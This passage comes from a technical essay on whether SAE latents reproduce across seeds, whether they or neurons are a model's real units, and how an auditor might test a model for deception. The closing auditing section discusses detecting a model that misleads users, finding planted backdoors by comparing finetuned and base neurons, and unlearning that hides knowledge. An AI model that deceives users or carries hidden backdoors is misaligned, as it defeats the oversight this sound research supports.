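Wang and colleagues trained pairs of ordered SAEs on Pythia 70M, one on text from the Pile and the other on text from Dolma. With the same seed, the mean cosine between matched latents was about 0.8 and the order was almost identical, despite the different data. With different seeds, the cosine and the similarity in order were both much lower. The researchers think much of the same-seed agreement was there at the start, because the later latents in an ordered SAE barely move during training. Sharing a seed had a smaller effect on Matryoshka SAEs, whose latents moved more.

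Anyone using Gemma Scope can check whether the shared seed influenced agreement between two dictionaries by counting how many matched latents have the same position in both. With 16,384 latents and unrelated initializations, a matched pair would share a position about once in 16,384 times. A much higher rate would show that the seed had an effect.

### Agreeing on the wrong direction

When runs start from independent initializations, their agreement can't come from a shared starting point, but they can still converge on the same mistake. Suppose each run's version of a latent has a cosine of $c$ with the true feature. If the two runs' errors are unrelated, the errors are nearly perpendicular in a high-dimensional space, so the two versions should have a cosine of about $c^2$ with each other, which is lower than $c$. If their cosine is higher than $c$, the runs share some of their errors.

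The synthetic experiment by Wang and colleagues shows both patterns. They trained ten seeds of each type on data with 100 known features in 80 dimensions:

| SAE | Mean cosine with true features, $c$ | $c^2$ | Mean cosine between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Matryoshka, fixed widths | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Ordered | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The ordered SAEs agree with each other about as much as they would if their errors were unrelated. The TopK SAEs agree with each other more than with the true features, so they must have learned some of the same wrong directions. The prediction for unrelated errors is only approximate, because it squares an average and latents differ in quality, but unrelated errors should not make agreement higher than correctness. In a second synthetic test, with 32 features in 16 dimensions, ordered SAEs had no such advantage over TopK.

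Song and colleagues describe agreement between runs as a practical lower bound on recovery of the true features. This holds when the runs' errors are unrelated, because $c^2$ is at most $c$, but not when the runs make the same mistakes.

A training constraint can guarantee that every run makes the same mistakes. For example, if every run used the same random decoder directions and trained only the encoder, the dictionaries would agree perfectly but contain nothing learned from the network.

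### Should papers report agreement?

Song and colleagues argue that papers introducing or sharing SAEs should report agreement between seeds alongside reconstruction and sparsity. If other researchers are to reuse a dictionary and its descriptions, the findings shouldn't depend on one training run. Researchers who edit a model by changing a latent also assume that the latent is well defined. The extra computation is modest, because two or three runs are enough for a reliable average.

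They don't ask this of every project. Someone using an SAE for a single investigation may do better to use the compute for longer training, and should then list the missing check as a limitation. They also say that agreement cannot replace tests of faithfulness, which check whether an explanation reflects what the model does, because a highly reproducible dictionary can still give plausible but false explanations. A dictionary that is not reproducible can still be useful for exploration.

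They also raise the risk that agreement favours common patterns. Latents for minority groups or languages with little training data may reappear less often, so researchers would overlook them if they filter by reproducibility, which pooling does automatically.

Song and colleagues also suggest using agreement to choose settings such as $k$, because reconstruction always improves as $k$ grows and so can't be used to pick the best value. Choosing settings this way seems riskier than only reporting agreement, because any method that restricts the dictionary would then look better, whether or not the restriction is right.

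Two or three runs give an average for the dictionary but little information about any one latent. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs to get reliable rates for individual latents, which few projects have the compute to do. Lim and colleagues' classifier needs less compute. It predicts whether a latent is stable from six statistics, such as crowding and average activation. Because none of these depends on the number of dimensions, a classifier fitted on one model also works on larger models and on one from another family. It could flag doubtful latents in a dictionary that has no second seed, but its predictions can't replace training one.

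### What a fair test needs

A fair test starts each run independently, including the encoder weights, the decoder weights and any cluster centres, since k-means depends on its own seed. Data order is a separate source of randomness. Brzozowski and Chung note that Paulo and Belrose, like Song and colleagues, varied the starting weights but kept the data order fixed, while Fel and colleagues varied the order but kept the starting dictionary fixed. Their numbers therefore measure different things. Recording agreement throughout training also helps, because it shows whether the runs converged from different starting points or only kept the similarity they started with.

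A method that trains dictionaries to agree should reconstruct at least as well as the baseline at the same sparsity and have a similar number of live latents. Otherwise it could raise agreement by discarding the latents that are hard to reproduce. The baseline needs as much training as the new method, since ordinary SAEs agree more the longer they train.

Finally, latents need a check that doesn't depend on agreement. With synthetic data, researchers can compare latents with the true features. In a real model, they can remove a latent and its counterpart in turn and compare the effects on the output, as Li did for image models. Benchmark averages such as SAEBench scores are weaker evidence, because SAEs with random components score nearly as well on some of them.

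The L1 penalty that Delisle and Tan added to TopK SAEs raised agreement between independent seeds on GPT-2 without worsening reconstruction. This makes it a good candidate for Li's removal test, which could be run on those SAEs with and without the penalty. If the penalty increased the number of latents with counterparts but not the number with matching effects, it would have aligned the directions without making the latents interchangeable.

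## If a latent is not unique, can the model still be using it?

Yes, a latent found in only one dictionary can still lie in a part of activation space that the model depends on. Its absence from other dictionaries is mostly evidence about SAE training.

### From "another dictionary lacks it" to "the model doesn't use it"

One could argue that the model doesn't use a latent if another good SAE, trained on the same activations, contains no counterpart of it. This follows if the model computes with a fixed list of variables and every good SAE finds that list, because a latent missing from one good SAE then can't be on the list.

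This argument assumes that the other SAE found the whole list, and the seed experiments don't support that assumption. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, 38 percent of latents were neither stable nor unstable, and these reappeared in about 60 percent of runs on average. A latent with that rate is missing from any one other dictionary 40 percent of the time, and from three others about 6 percent of the time ($0.4^3$). One missing counterpart is therefore weak evidence, though it does make the latent somewhat less likely to matter, because unstable latents contributed less to GPT-2's predictions on average.

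The last step can fail even if both SAEs are as good as possible. In the earlier four-dimensional example, two dictionaries span the same space but share no latents at the usual threshold. If later layers use that space, removing a latent from either dictionary can change the output. So a model can depend on the information a latent carries without having a variable that corresponds to that latent.

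### Why an effect does not make a latent a unit

Many directions in a subspace that the model uses affect the output when removed, so a change in output after removing a latent doesn't show that the model uses that latent in particular. Suppose the activation is (3, 3) and two neurons in the next layer compute $\text{ReLU}(x_1-2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_2-2)$. The table shows the effect of subtracting 2 units along different directions.

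| Direction of the edit | New activation | Neuron reading $x_1$ | Neuron reading $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | (3, 3) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 3) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (3, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ | (1.59, 1.59) | 0 | 0 |
| $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$ | (1.59, 4.41) | 0 | 2.41 |

Every edit changes the output, but only edits along the axes change just one of the two neurons. A researcher whose dictionary had a latent along (1, 1) would see the largest combined drop and might conclude that the latent is a single variable, although the next layer processes it as two variables.

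The axes are special here only because of the ReLU. If the next layer were linear, any pair of coordinates for the plane would describe its computation equally well. Another part of the model might also use the sum $x_1 + x_2$, and for that part the diagonal would be the natural unit. Whether a direction is a unit or a mixture can therefore depend on which part of the model uses it.

The effect of removing a latent also needs a baseline. If a later neuron reads the activation along $w$, removing a latent with activation $f$ and direction $d$ changes the neuron's input by $f\,(w\cdot d)$, which is rarely exactly zero, even for a random $d$. A more informative test compares editing the latent with edits of the same size along other directions in the same subspace, and checks whether editing the latent changes one behaviour more selectively.

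### What the real units might be

Peng and colleagues argue that discrete features exist and that SAEs can find them. They give the example of someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree" for both. The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree alone. That takes "sidewalktree" plus another invented word meaning "no sidewalk", which is no shorter than using separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk". If situations vary enough, a short vocabulary that describes them briefly will contain the separate words. Peng and colleagues compare this with concepts that have words in nearly all human languages, such as "river", "five" and "red".

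On this view, we should expect latents to be missing from dictionaries that are too narrow to hold every atom. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusion of their uniqueness theorem is so strong that one could take it as evidence against their postulate. An important test is therefore whether seeds would agree given enough width, enough training and the right $k$. But the theory is about how to describe a representation, and their experiments used text embeddings, which are a model's final output. Even a unique dictionary would not show which of its latents later layers use.

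Paulo and Belrose draw the more modest conclusion from their seed experiments that an SAE's latents are a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of what the model uses. Leask and colleagues similarly recommend choosing a width to suit the task. This position fits the results on seeds, width and decomposition without assuming that such a list exists. It is also enough for much practical work. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent fires on Arabic, and removing it hurts predictions of Arabic, even if another dictionary divides the language differently. But without a complete list to check, we can't claim that a model has no feature of a given kind. We also have to show that SAEs are useful compared with simpler methods, since SAEs with random components came close to fully trained ones on several benchmarks.

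The assumption of discrete features might be wrong. In a 2024 essay, *The "strong" feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind distinguishes the claim that some features are directions in activation space from the claim that essentially everything a network computes works this way. Finding thousands of convincing latents supports the weaker claim but does not establish the stronger one.

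SAEs assume that a feature is a single number, that a linear projection can read it from the activation, and that the activation is the sum of its features' contributions. The last assumption can fail even when the first two hold. Suppose later neurons read $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$ from the activation (3, 1). Each is a single number that a linear projection can read, but their contributions along (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal are (3, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2), which add up to (5, 3) instead of (3, 1). An SAE that reconstructs the activation correctly can't have three latents that make these contributions, even though the model uses all three features.

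Smith also uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a chess program that "thinks it should get its queen out early" although nothing in the program represents that rule. The tendency results from many other computations. A language model could likewise mislead people in some situations without having a variable for deception.

Other researchers keep the idea of units but allow them more than one dimension. Engels et al. (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, call a multidimensional feature irreducible if it can't be split into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. They found circles in language model activations for the days of the week and the months of the year. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Moving an activation to another day's position on the circle changed the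 model's answer accordingly.

If the circle is the unit, no single latent on it is a unit, and two dictionaries that place their latents at different points can both be right. A 2024 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread argues that multidimensional features would require little change to most interpretability work. In its account, linearity matters more, meaning that adding vectors combines features and scaling up a vector makes its feature stronger. That is reassuring for methods that edit activations, but less so for methods that count or match individual latents.

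### Are the units neurons after all?

The neurons in a single trained model are fixed, so they don't vary with a random seed as SAE latents do. They also account for the whole output of an MLP block, which is the sum of each neuron's activation times a fixed vector, plus at most a constant. Neurons therefore meet two of the three requirements for canonical units, uniqueness and completeness, and only atomicity is in dispute.

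Cammarata audited neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Its neurons can have positive or negative activations, so Cammarata counted each sign, or pole, separately. About 90 percent of poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Cammarata stresses that these figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single job.

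Many firings that look unrelated have a common history. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also reinterprets the image-model circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to be spread across unrelated dog neurons. If the network were storing the car feature there, later neurons should read the combination back out, but Cammarata found none that do. Looking for later neurons that read a feature is a better test of whether the network uses it than judging whether a neuron's firings look related.

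Tigges and colleagues made more controlled measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks, called experts. They kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 percent to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. They also grouped each neuron's firings by which components drive the neuron and which use its output. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some were polysemantic.

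A language model given written descriptions of the neurons predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but this was an easy test because the alternative was random text. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description, which repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" to the output both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and when a prompt asks who wrote one of the Gospels. An automatic description based on the neuron's inputs doesn't mention John, which is why it matters to look at what a neuron writes. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. However, making a model get a fact wrong usually required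 changing many neurons, which generally represented related concepts. A neuron may therefore be readable without being the unit in which the model stores a fact.

The main quantitative objection is the amount of neuron activity a model needs. With the same 2.9 percent limit on the rise in loss, inneratom-ai found that the number of neurons needed per token rose twentyfold across Gemma 3, from about 14,000 to about 286,000, or roughly 4,600 in each of the largest model's 62 layers. The number rose about sixfold across Qwen3 and only 1.4-fold across IBM's Granite.

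The same analysis found that Tigges and colleagues' figure leaves out an expert that processes every token. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18 percent of active neurons instead of 7.8 percent, although a different way of ranking neurons needs only 12 percent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the tokens with a clustering algorithm instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run that check on the model Tigges and colleagues used.

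These counts are for preserving predictions in general. A single behaviour may involve far fewer neurons, and Arora and colleagues built a method for tracing circuits directly on neurons. Their circuits don't depend on a second dictionary, but the number of neurons included still depends on the threshold for counting a neuron as important.

Neurons and SAE latents may also suit different places in the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects compressed, overlapping features in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons, because overlap everywhere would create too much interference and the residual stream needs compression more. Linsefors also cites a weight-decomposition method that found fewer active MLP components than neurons. If this view is right, the residual stream, where many of the seed experiments trained their SAEs, would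 still need to be decomposed even if neurons were readable.

Reactions to Cammarata's essay were divided. According to the news summary *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. These replies came before Tigges and colleagues, and Shone and Dunlap, published their measurements, so they respond to the essay's argument, not to the later data.

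*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) starts from the field's original purpose, which included explaining and anticipating harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Removing weak neurons on ordinary text doesn't test whether interpretability can do this. A neuron that contributes little to average loss might matter on the rare inputs that concern an auditor, just as a rare latent might.

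Neurons also provide a unique set of units only within one model. Across Bricken and colleagues' two transformers, neurons matched less well than latents did. That is a problem for finding units shared by all networks, but not for auditing a particular one.

### An auditor looks for deception

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale, from claims that a feature is present in the representation to claims that explain the network's computation. A classifier that succeeds on the activations supports only a claim near the bottom of this scale. Claims near the top require intervening on the feature and measuring the change in behaviour. An auditor who trains an SAE on a model's activations and finds, or doesn't find, a latent labelled "deception" could make claims at several of these levels, and each could be wrong for different reasons.

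| Claim | What threatens it most | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | Decomposition | Labelled test passages, including near misses |
| This is the model's own variable | Seed, width and decomposition | Several dictionaries, then selective interventions |
| There is no such latent, so there is no such concept | Seed and width | A classifier trained on labelled examples |
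| This circuit has five parts | Width and decomposition, then seed | Tracing it again and comparing the total effect |

If the latent separates deceptive from honest passages in new text, the activations contain information that distinguishes them, even if other dictionaries have no such latent. The label may still be wrong, because the latent could be a compound that responds to secrecy or crime. Passages that separate these things would help, such as one in which someone keeps a secret without deceiving anyone or tells an obvious lie as a joke. The auditor also needs cases in which the model itself misleads a user, since a latent that fires on stories about con artists may not track the model's own conduct. Running the same test on a copy of the model with random weights would show whether the words alone can produce the result.

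To claim that a latent is the model's own variable, the auditor needs to know how often it reappears across seeds, and whether it also appears at other widths and sparsity levels when compared by activations as well as directions. To test for a compound, the auditor can take the "secrecy" component out of the latent's direction and see whether removing the rest still changes deceptive answers. Chanin and colleagues did this with the letter S in "short". Removing the latent's counterparts in other dictionaries should have the same effect, and that effect should be more selective than the effect of removing other directions in the same subspace. Passing all these checks would support the claim that the model has a variable close to this direction, though the variable could have further dimensions.

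**A missing latent does not show that the model lacks the concept.** Suppose a deception latent appears in 60 percent of SAE training runs. One dictionary would miss it 40 percent of the time, but five would all miss it only about 1 percent of the time. If the latent appeared in only 5 percent of runs, five dictionaries would all miss it 77 percent of the time, and an auditor would need 59 for a 95 percent chance of finding it. Training more seeds is therefore a poor way to search for latents that rarely appear. A wider dictionary might include the concept, but it might also divide it into latents for financial fraud, bluffing in games and false excuses, with none for deception in general.

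An auditor can avoid the dictionary by training a classifier on labelled examples of deception. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons chosen without labels detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If the classifier fails too, the examples may not resemble the deception that matters, or the behaviour may come from many computations without any variable that represents it, as with Dennett's chess program. The auditor then has to test behaviour directly, but behavioural tests can also miss things. Most of the "unlearning" methods that Shone and Dunlap tested, which aim to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, appeared to hide that knowledge instead of removing it.

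If the auditor has an earlier version of the model, they can also search by comparing neurons. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in its base version, which helped an auditor find backdoors and other hidden behaviours that researchers had planted. This doesn't require matching two dictionaries, because finetuning starts from the base model's neurons. It is less useful for behaviour that the base model already had.

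Whether a circuit has five parts depends partly on the dictionary. If a wider SAE splits each of five latents into three, the same computation has fifteen parts, and a narrower SAE might merge two of the five. The random seed also affects which latents appear. If each latent reappeared independently at the average rate from the GPT-2 experiment, about 0.75, all five would be present in only 24 percent of dictionaries. Latents in a circuit are probably more important than average and so more stable, but even at a rate of 0.9 each, the figure is 59 percent.

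Li's removal tests repeat an intervention across seeds, but only for single latents in image models. To check a circuit in a similar way, researchers could trace it independently in dictionaries with different seeds and widths, remove each version as a whole and compare the changes in the model's output. If the changes agreed while the number of latents varied, the auditor could still report which information the model passes between layers and what happens without it, but not that the circuit has five parts.
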